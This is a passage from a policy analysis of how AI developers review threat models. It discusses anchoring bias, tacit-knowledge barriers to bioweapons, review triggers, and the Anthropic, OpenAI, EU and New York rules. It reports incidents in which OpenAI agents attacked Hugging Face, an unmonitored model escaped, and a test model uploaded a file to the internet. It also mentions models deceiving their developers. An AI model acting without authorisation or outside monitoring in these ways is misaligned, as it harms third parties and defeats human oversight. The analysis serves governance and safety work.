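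A signpost needs results that are easy to tell apart. The AI group in the original trial had 77 people. In a group that size, a 25% success rate means about 19 people succeed and a 5% rate means about four, so one is very unlikely to be mistaken for the other by chance. The forecasters' median prediction for 2030 was 11%, or eight or nine people, which would be much harder to distinguish from 5%.

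The size of the change depends on whose judgement the analyst uses. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also converts an AI capability into a yearly risk, and estimates an increase from 0.15% to 1.0%, nearly sevenfold. The equivalent increase in the institute's 2025 study was fivefold, and neither conversion is based on observed attacks.

Experts may also disagree about what a signpost means. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about AI that automates AI research. Some people expect such automation to transform the economy, while others doubt that it would have dramatic effects. If two members of a team disagree in this way, they should agree before the test on what each possible result would change, because afterwards both can claim that the result supports them.

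### Limits of the forecasting record

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check these risk estimates directly. If the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without one would therefore barely help to decide between the two estimates, even though they differ fivefold. Forecasters can build a record by predicting test scores and trial results, but the 15 most accurate forecasters in the laboratory survey show that such a record may do little to settle the final risk.

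The choice of panel also affects the forecast. The 2025 biological study recruited partly from AI biosecurity workshops and think tanks, where people already worried about the danger may be more common. Employees of AI companies know more about forthcoming models, but the 2023 foresight paper noted that many experts predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it.

Survey questions can distort the answers further. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised a question that offered only slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 as answers, leaving no suitable choice for anyone who expected something else. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics also identified an error in how it had presented the results of this question.

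Vague signals are a particular problem for horizon scanning. "Agents are becoming more autonomous" will be true almost every year, so analysts can't use it to decide when to change a threat model. They can use a more specific signal, such as "an agent completes a named network test without help", which is also easier to check. But a specific signal is easier to miss, because the same ability might first appear somewhere nobody is looking.

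Some of the most useful information is secret. In 2023 the UK government judged it "highly likely" that governments would lack full insight into companies' progress. A scan based on public sources may therefore pick up a new ability only when a company announces it. Biosecurity teams also have reason to keep their own signposts secret, since an attacker could use a precise public list to learn which obstacles matter most. They can still record the signposts privately, with dates and probabilities, and let a trusted outsider check them later.

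## Anchoring and institutional inertia

A signpost is useful only if people change their estimates enough when they see it. Often they don't because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting estimate when new evidence arrives. Organisations also have practical reasons to revise late, such as the cost of new tests, and these need different remedies from anchoring.

### The anchoring experiments

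The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose number was 10, and 45% among those whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

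People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. One group of high school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, and another group had five seconds to estimate the same product in reverse order. The median answers were 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320.

In a related experiment, most participants chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red rather than on drawing one from a bag that was half red, although the first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the 90% and adjust too little. Threat models often describe a chain of steps, so an analyst who does this will overestimate the chance that a long route to harm succeeds. The same habit leads people to underestimate the chance that at least one part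 of a complex system fails, so the analyst may also put too much trust in a set of safeguards that must all work.

Anchoring was one of ten effects that replicated consistently when Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The anchoring questions were about matters such as the height of Mount Everest.

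The size of the anchoring effect is less certain. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a normal distribution, the average person given a high anchor would answer higher than about 80% of people given a low one. The effect remained large after adjustment for journals' preference for positive results. But it was smaller or absent when anchors were random numbers or participants were offered incentives, which qualifies the 1974 finding about payment. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

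Professionals also seem susceptible to anchoring. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences, possibly making court rulings biased* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis of 29 studies of legal decisions. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in the others, with some signs of publication bias. The researchers called it "common wisdom" that legal professionals perform no significantly better than laypeople, though they found preliminary signs that expertise might matter. They also concluded that a legal cap on damages can become an anchor and raise awards. A capability threshold might similarly influence the evaluators who apply it, although these studies didn't test that.

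The closest experiment to threat modelling is a 1989 study of US Army intelligence analysts, described in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). Pairs of analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take, then received 45 further pieces of intelligence. Although the new evidence supported the two most likely routes equally, analysts generally became more confident in their first choice. They usually recognised contradictory reports as contradictory, but gave them less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception.

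### From the laboratory to a written assessment

A team that revises its threat model slowly isn't necessarily anchored. Last year's threat model contains a year's worth of evidence and argument, so staying near it may be correct, whereas the number in the wheel-of-fortune experiment contained no information about the United Nations. In most anchoring experiments, individuals also give a quick number, while a team may debate a document for months. That debate might correct its members' errors, or reinforce them if everyone has read the same previous version.

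The experiments give good reason to expect that seeing an old estimate will influence people who are trying to be accurate. Random numbers tend to have weaker effects, so an estimate from respected colleagues may well be a stronger anchor than a number spun on a wheel.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, applied this research to the CIA, drawing on articles he had written for its analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he warned that analysts who take over a subject may anchor on their predecessors' judgements. Analysts who revise their own estimates also usually change them too little. In another chapter, *Keeping an Open Mind*, he compared habitual lines of thought to a path that becomes a rut.

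Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* that people tend to give more weight to the first few pieces of information, although when the world is changing these are also the most likely to be out of date. The first information about AI came mostly from observing chatbots.

Vague wording can hide the problem. In Heuer's example, an analyst wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week", meaning a probability of about 30%. A colleague who helped him write the article thought it was about 80%. A team that keeps such a sentence from one edition to the next can't tell whether its estimate has changed.

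### How far an estimate should move

Bayes' rule shows how far an estimate should move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that AI agents have removed a particular obstacle for attackers. A test then produces a result that is four times as likely if the obstacle is gone as if it remains. The odds that it is gone were 1 to 19 before the test and are 4 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

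An anchored analyst who raises an estimate from 5% to 8% treats the evidence as only about 1.65 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, even though the revision looks substantial. The estimate falls further below what the evidence supports if the analyst discounts later results in the same way.

| Independent results of equal strength | Correct estimate | Anchored estimate |
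|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 17% | 8% |
| Two | 46% | 13% |
| Three | 77% | 19% |

Likelihood ratios should be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Three benchmarks that test the same knowledge may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the risk. The likelihood ratio is also a judgement, so an analyst who reports 8% because the test was badly designed may be right. A team should therefore ask for the ratio before the new probability. If the analyst answers "four" and then "8%", the two answers are inconsistent.

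### Why organisations revise late

An organisation can be slow even when its analysts have updated correctly.

Existing tests are one cause of inertia. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) is a set of questions that, in biology, mainly measures whether a model has dangerous knowledge. The paper addresses the objection that materials or equipment might be the real obstacle, arguing that automation and outsourcing could weaken those obstacles and that some knowledge helps people get around them. That was a reasonable defence of the test in 2024, but a developer can easily rerun such questions on every new model, while a laboratory trial takes months. A company may therefore keep a threat model partly because it has a convenient test for it. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts said that testing was lagging behind AI capabilities, and that biology's variability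 and reliance on tacit knowledge made measurement even harder.

Evaluators may keep an old test even when a better one exists, because new questions make it harder to tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the test. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological uplift likewise makes results comparable over time but can delay a change to a better baseline.

Revisions also take time to approve. They may need agreement from researchers, security staff, lawyers and executives, any of whom can hold up a revision that would delay a product. OpenAI apparently still hasn't published the promised rewrite of its framework, though the reason isn't public.

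Thresholds become harder to change once they are in a policy, and harder still once they are in law. A company can amend its own policy in weeks if its leaders agree. If the threshold comes from a statute, legislators have to change it. Until they do, the company may find it simpler to keep its internal threshold the same.

A company facing a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI might fear that revising its threat model would look like an admission that the old one was wrong. But keeping the old version after a serious incident could look like negligence. Lawyers might disagree about which is worse, and their disagreement could delay a decision.

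Staff trained on one scenario can miss another. A team of virologists will probably notice that a model's answers about viruses have improved before it notices that an agent has obtained someone else's login details. The CIA's *Combating Mindset* describes a related problem, in which analysts under pressure skimp on evaluating evidence and challenging assumptions, and production units favour people with ready explanations.

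Asking analysts privately for their current estimates can help separate institutional delay from anchoring. If their estimates have changed but the official document hasn't, the delay is institutional. If neither has changed, the analysts may be anchored, or the new evidence may be weak.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The longest-running example is a disagreement about tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. If making a biological weapon depends on this skill, a chatbot's instructions will help a novice much less than they seem to.

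In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, used the history of weapons programmes to show that gathering information and expertise doesn't guarantee success. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that scientists designed in Russia and sent to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory received detailed protocols and samples but needed five years to start production. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three further years of testing.

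Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to defining tacit knowledge as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some of it is held by individuals who may not know they have it, some exists only in a team that works together, and some comes from the way an organisation runs. Novices can't easily spot errors in AI instructions. Even a capable person would have to combine many stages of work, and most assessments look only at the first. In covert programmes, secrecy also makes it harder for people to learn from one another.

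Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and to past efforts to document laboratory procedures for viruses. From these cases they identify "elements of success" that a language model can put into words. They then question three AI models from 2024 about a virological test case and judge the guidance accurate. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, also complained that benchmarks overlook how AI can help people who already have skills.

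The main disagreement is over how much of the necessary skill can be taught in words, and each side's evidence covers a different part of that question. The Soviet case involved industrial production by a state, with no AI to answer questions, so it's a poor guide to smaller projects. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn a difficult technical task alone, but it is one success in chemistry, with no count of those who tried and failed. Living organisms are also more sensitive to handling than chemicals are. The dialogues show that the model can give accurate instructions, but they don't show whether people could follow them, since nobody had to carry them out.

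Later evidence favours Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on lone novices. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with newer models than Brent and McKelvey had used were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them. That makes it hard to accept Brent and McKelvey's conclusion that the 2024 models were "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons, at least if "users" includes beginners. However, the trial's margin of error was wide, so the models may still have helped.

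Brent and McKelvey's argument is stronger for people with training. Models now outperform most expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions, which suggests that part of what specialists learned through practice can be put into words. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects language models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to gain. Trained biologists also have the hands-on skills that novices lack.

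In January 2024, George Mason University summarised Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI doesn't overcome the knowledge barrier because new tools require new expertise. Her argument still applies to laboratory work and to integrating a whole programme, but it has become weaker for software because agents can now operate some of those tools, if unreliably.

For now, a threat model should treat tacit knowledge as a strong barrier for a lone novice and a weaker one for a trained biologist, rather than as a single barrier for everyone. Its strength for a small, organised team is unknown, because no public trial has tested such a team on a whole project.

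### When the early estimate was too high

Anchoring can also preserve an exaggerated fear. Suppose a team starts with a 40% chance that a danger is real, and a good test then gives a result that is four times more likely if the danger isn't real than if it is. The estimate should fall to about 14%. An analyst who discounts evidence as heavily as the one in the earlier example would report 29%, and might defend expensive safeguards for years on that basis.

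Threat modelling itself may add to the problem. Heuer noted that building a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more probable. Adding a plausible detail can also make a scenario seem more probable, even though each extra condition makes it less likely.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this kind of exaggeration has a long history in biosecurity. Since the 1980s, people have feared that one technology after another, including DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI, would remove the need for expertise. She blames such fears for costly, ineffective projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

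Past false alarms about amateur biological weapons give an expert good reason to ask for evidence of practical success. But they are weak evidence about AI, which can answer follow-up questions in a way that a printed protocol can't. An expert who dismisses AI because CRISPR didn't produce a wave of amateur weapons could be anchored on a low estimate of the risk.

### The case for leaving things alone

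Some inertia is useful. The CIA also acknowledges that analysts' settled views are usually right when they come from long study. The Strategist's *ASPI recommends* quotes the former CIA analyst Jack Davis as saying that such mindsets help "get the production out on time" between the events that become chapter headings in history books. This benefit is limited for threat models, which exist largely to address those events.

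Teams that frequently revise their threat models can also mistake noise for change. If 10% of novices could complete a task, trials with 77 people would typically give success rates between about 3% and 17%. A team that rewrote its threat model after each trial might report a rising danger one year and a falling one the next, although nothing had changed. It would also lose the long series of comparable results it needed to detect a real trend.

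The best argument for keeping a threat model stable is that fixed rules bind people even when they would rather not follow them. A company that can reinterpret its threat model whenever a safeguard becomes expensive has not promised much. Some companies have weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

That argument applies more to duties than to estimates. A company can change its published probability of a danger while keeping its required safeguards, and argue separately for changing those. If it kept the estimate fixed too, it would only hide the reason for the safeguards.

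### Which remedies help

Warning people about anchoring is easy but unreliable. Heuer cites evidence that biases persist after people learn about them. Legal researchers whose work Palo Alto University summarises, however, list awareness of anchoring and personal accountability for accuracy as methods with some support, though they found too few studies to analyse. They also found that seeing several prominent numbers seems to reduce the influence of any one of them, so a reviewer could receive a range of relevant figures along with last year's estimate.

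Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a more elaborate method, has mixed results. It asks people to score each piece of evidence against every explanation and to consider what counts against each one. Cheikes and colleagues tested it on 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants used 60 pieces of evidence to assess three explanations for an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The researchers arranged the evidence so that an early favourite ended up weaker than a rival, but on average both groups still ranked the early favourite first. The method didn't significantly reduce anchoring, but it did reduce the tendency to overweight favourable evidence, though only among people without professional experience. The test can't rule out a useful effect, because it had so few participants and they sometimes disagreed with the researchers about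 the evidence.

Independent re-estimation addresses anchoring more directly. Two or three analysts receive the evidence without the old figure and write down their estimates and reasons before comparing them with it. Heuer suggested rethinking a problem from scratch but admitted that no experiment had shown it would work. Tversky and Kahneman's results offer indirect support, because changing how they asked for a probability changed the answers. People who chose extreme values themselves were overconfident, and events they considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time. People who were given those values and asked to state the odds were too cautious, assigning an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. A team could ask for estimates both ways and investigate any large gap. In a small field, most specialists will already know the old figure, so at least one estimate should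 come from an outsider.

Putting dates on assumptions makes old evidence easier to spot. Readers might simply accept "novices cannot do this", but "novices with mid-2025 models rarely did this" gives them a reason to ask about newer models. The date doesn't correct anyone's estimate, but adding it takes almost no effort.

A red team, whose job is to attack the organisation's reasoning, can find routes the original team left out, as the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did. Red teams have an incentive to find danger, so the organisation should also ask one to argue that the current estimate is too high.

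Written conditions for changing one's mind can include likelihood ratios. Before a repeat of the novice trial, people who disagree about whether tacit knowledge is still a strong barrier could each state how much more likely a 25% success rate would be if it no longer were, and do the same for a 5% rate. When the result arrives, Bayes' rule gives each person a new estimate, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. Ratios are better than a single pass mark because people might ignore a result of 24% if the mark were 25%.

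An organisation whose approval process takes a year can still publish a short, dated note when its estimate changes, without waiting for a full policy revision. It can also run the old and new tests on the same few models for one round, which costs more but shows how scores on the two tests relate.

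## When to review a threat model

A company can publish a dated note within days of changing an estimate, but someone has to review the estimate first. An organisation can schedule reviews in advance on a fixed calendar, or it can use revision triggers, which are events or measurements that oblige it to reopen the threat model whatever the date.

### Why most rules use both

If a company reviews its threat model on a fixed schedule, outsiders can easily see when it has missed a review. Regular reviews also catch slow drift, such as a series of releases that each add too little risk to raise an alarm. But a change that comes the week after a review would go unexamined until the next one if the company relied on the schedule alone.

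A trigger can prompt a review within days, provided somebody notices the signal, understands it and is willing to report it. Otherwise no review happens, and outsiders can't tell that one was due. Most regimes therefore use triggers for sudden changes and scheduled reviews to catch whatever the triggers miss.

Anthropic's 2024 policy was an early example of combining compute and time limits. It required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with efficiency gains) or six months of improvements made since a model's initial training. The time limit had previously been three months. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied on regular Risk Reports instead.

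### The arithmetic of delay

If a measured ability doubles every *d* months and reviews come every *T* months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews.

| Ability doubles every | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

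Most recent estimates of the doubling time for AI agents fall between three and five months, while an older one was about seven. At the older rate, Anthropic's move from assessments every three months to every six raised the growth between assessments from 1.3 times to 1.8. At a doubling time of four months, the same move raises it from 1.7 to 2.8. A fixed interval therefore allows more growth between assessments as progress speeds up.

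The evidence in a review may also be old when the review is published. If it is *L* months old, the ability will have grown by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d) by the time the next review comes out. Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. With a report every six months and *d* at four months, a 30-day lag raises the growth factor from 2.8 to 3.4.

Human trials are much slower. The laboratory trial with novices ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A six-monthly review that relied on six-month-old results would be eightfold behind by the time the next review was due, as far behind as a yearly review that started with fresh evidence. When results take this long to appear, speeding up the tests would help more than reviewing more often.

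Risk doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to ability. If attackers already succeed at one step half the time, improving at that step can at most double their chance of completing the whole route. If another step is impossible for them, the improvement doesn't raise that chance.

Risk can also grow faster than ability. An agent with a two-hour time horizon at 50% reliability would almost never complete an attack that takes an expert 16 hours. After its time horizon doubled three times, it would succeed about half the time. The formula therefore shows how outdated a measurement is, but it doesn't measure the increase in risk.

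### What the current rules cover

| Rule | Calendar | Triggers | What developers review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | A riskier or significantly more capable model of its own | Threat models, explicitly |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Framework at least every 12 months | Doubts about the framework or a model, serious incidents, test results | The framework and each model's risks |
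| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework every year; summaries of internal-use risks every three months by default | Criteria the developer chooses | Mainly the framework document |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework every year; summaries of internal-use risks every three months by default | Criteria the developer chooses | Mainly the framework document |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to specify the threat models and explain how the company chose them. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It has 30 days to publish one for a significantly riskier internal model.

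Anthropic refined these off-cycle rules in May 2026, but both still concern only its own models. If criminals find a new way to use AI, or a competitor releases powerful open weights, Anthropic can wait for the next Risk Report. The 30 days also start only when the company concludes that an internal model is riskier, however long that takes.

The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. It requires them to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they doubt a framework's adequacy or their own compliance, according to the law firm BCLP.

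Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on training compute, user access or what a model can do with its tools. Depending on the results, a developer may have to do a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks again. That could lead the developer to review a threat model, but developers don't have to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate", so an outdated threat model could stay in use because nobody questioned it.

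OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how it applies the Code. Every six months, it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work, but if the release is delayed, the old report stays in place.

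The California and New York laws mainly cover the framework document. The law firm Davis Polk treats the two states' framework duties as similar. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what a framework must describe, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The list doesn't include who might cause harm or how. A developer could therefore complete its yearly review without reviewing any of its threat models.

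Both state laws also require a framework to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", so a developer with no such criteria seems to have nothing to describe. New York can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. These penalties make written triggers enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to write few.

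New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much tighter, at 72 hours. But its definition of a critical safety incident requires a death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and might not have qualified.

The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter recommended updating it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. An ability that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in two years. At that pace, legislators would do better to require reviews of threat models than to write the threat models into law.

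### A trigger table

Under these rules, developers choose most of their own triggers. The table below lists one possible set. The costs are rough judgements, since developers don't publish what their reviews cost.

| Trigger | Signal | Who sees it first | Assumption to reopen | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | A model gets a browser, an account or control of equipment | The product team | A person has to carry out each step | Days of testing, perhaps a late launch |
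| Capability result | A model passes a named test that every earlier model failed | Evaluators | This step is too hard for AI | Weeks of retesting, and blocked requests from legitimate users |
| Observed attack | Attackers use AI for a task the threat model gives to people | Threat intelligence teams or victims | Skilled labour limits the number of targets | A few days of analysis |
| Incident | An agent does something nobody authorised | Staff who monitor agents, or the victim | Harm requires a malicious user | Paused tests or training |
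| Defence gained or lost | A supplier repairs its screening, or a government repeals a rule | Suppliers and regulators | The chance of success at that step | Low for a supposed loss, high for a supposed gain |
| Open-weight release | Anyone can download a model close to the best hosted ones | Everyone at once | The developer can monitor and ban attackers | About a week of testing |

A false report of a new defence is probably the most dangerous error in the table, because a company might relax its safeguards in response. A report that defences have improved should therefore need stronger evidence than a report that they have weakened.

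The organisation that sees a signal first may take months to share it. Anthropic detected GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used Claude, in September 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until November. Developers that depend on published threat intelligence should expect some review triggers to reach them late.

Most signals need only a short check at first. One person can spend a day working out whether the assumption still holds and whether any test or safeguard would change if it didn't. A full review is worth starting only if a test or safeguard would change.

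### Two events against the table

| | Doubts about AI research ability | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability result | Incident |
| When it would have fired | November 2025 | 20 July 2026 at the latest |
| New risk analysis | 10 February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Framework rewritten | 24 February 2026 | Not by early December 2026 |

In November 2025, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it had doubts about the lower of its two AI research thresholds. This is a practical trigger because comparing a new model with a named one is much easier than applying a threshold that nobody can measure confidently.

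Claude Opus 4.6 activated this trigger, and Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, about three months after launching Opus 4.5, the company rewrote its whole policy, partly because the policy's capability levels had proved ambiguous. It has reworded the AI research threshold twice since. The trigger gave Anthropic an early warning, but the company took much longer to define what it was looking for.

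The incident could have triggered a review of OpenAI's threat model on 11 July 2026, when the company's agents began attacking Hugging Face, rather than on 20 July, when the company traced the attack to them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped.

In its first account of the incident, OpenAI promised to discuss it with two safety bodies, but only after completing its own review. That review was still pending in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company can mark an assumption as failed while it investigates, though it makes sense to finish the investigation before rewriting a framework.

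OpenAI's safeguards changed sooner than its framework. The Next Web reported that by 18 August the company required closer monitoring for its most capable training runs, which took roughly 20% more computing power. In September, about six weeks after tracing the attack, OpenAI published a threat model that included harm without a malicious user. In early December, the framework was still the April 2025 version. An ability that doubles every four months would have grown about 30-fold between those two dates.

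An incident trigger might have prompted a review as early as October 2025, when an OpenAI model under test uploaded a file to the internet. The upload did far less harm than the later attack, but it cast doubt on the same assumption that an agent does only what people have authorised. Checking that assumption would have taken only a day. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to know about the upload at the time, and the public record doesn't establish that anyone did.

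### Who can reopen a threat model, and what to record

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, several senior managers and the executives can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department then decides which are necessary.

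Companies can reasonably restrict who changes a policy, but many more people should be able to reopen a threat model. Most people who see a signal first, such as evaluators and threat intelligence analysts, are not on either company's list. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, but a company can follow its policy while relying on an outdated threat model. Companies could let any of these people request a review and require a written answer within a week.

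Existing record-keeping rules mostly cover changes to documents. The EU Code requires a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of what changed and why. New York will require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Neither requirement covers a review that leaves the framework unchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether a company checked an assumption or forgot about it.

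A usable record would contain:

- the assumption in its exact wording, and when somebody last checked it
- the signal, with separate dates for when it occurred, when somebody noticed it and when somebody made a decision
- the old and new estimates, with the reasons and any disagreement
- the tests and safeguards that will change, or a statement that none will
- what would reverse the decision, and the date of the next review

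Recording a separate date for each step shows where the delays occurred. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began, then took another 29 days to promise a new framework. Faster detection might have limited the damage, but it would have done little to speed up the revision.

Developers can borrow some of this from existing frameworks. When OpenAI approves a model under its governance framework, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", each of which could trigger a review. A sample framework by METR (2025), which draws on the EU Code, has separate sections for the triggers of an assessment, its contents and the changelog.

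### The cost of constant review

Every review takes time from people who could be testing models. Anthropic lengthened its review interval in 2024 for this reason. In July 2026 it allowed Risk Reports to cover events only up to a date before publication, partly so that staff wouldn't have to add recent developments at short notice.

The staff time needed for reviews depends heavily on how the company organises them. Suppose a team of ten has 2,200 working days a year and a full review takes 100 of them.

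| Design | Working days a year | Share of the team's time |
|---|---|---|
| Full review every month | 1,200 | 55% |
| Full review every three months | 400 | 18% |
| Full review every six months, with 40 one-day checks and five ten-day partial reviews | 290 | 13% |

In this invented example, the combined design responds to new signals within days and takes less time than full reviews every quarter. It takes more time if many of the short checks lead to full reviews, but in that case the threat model probably needed them.

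The objection is strongest when the same people have to watch for signals, run tests and write reports. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter warned that staff at the Commission's AI Office constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a separate foresight unit. A small company may not be able to afford one, but it can give the daily checks to someone who doesn't run the tests.
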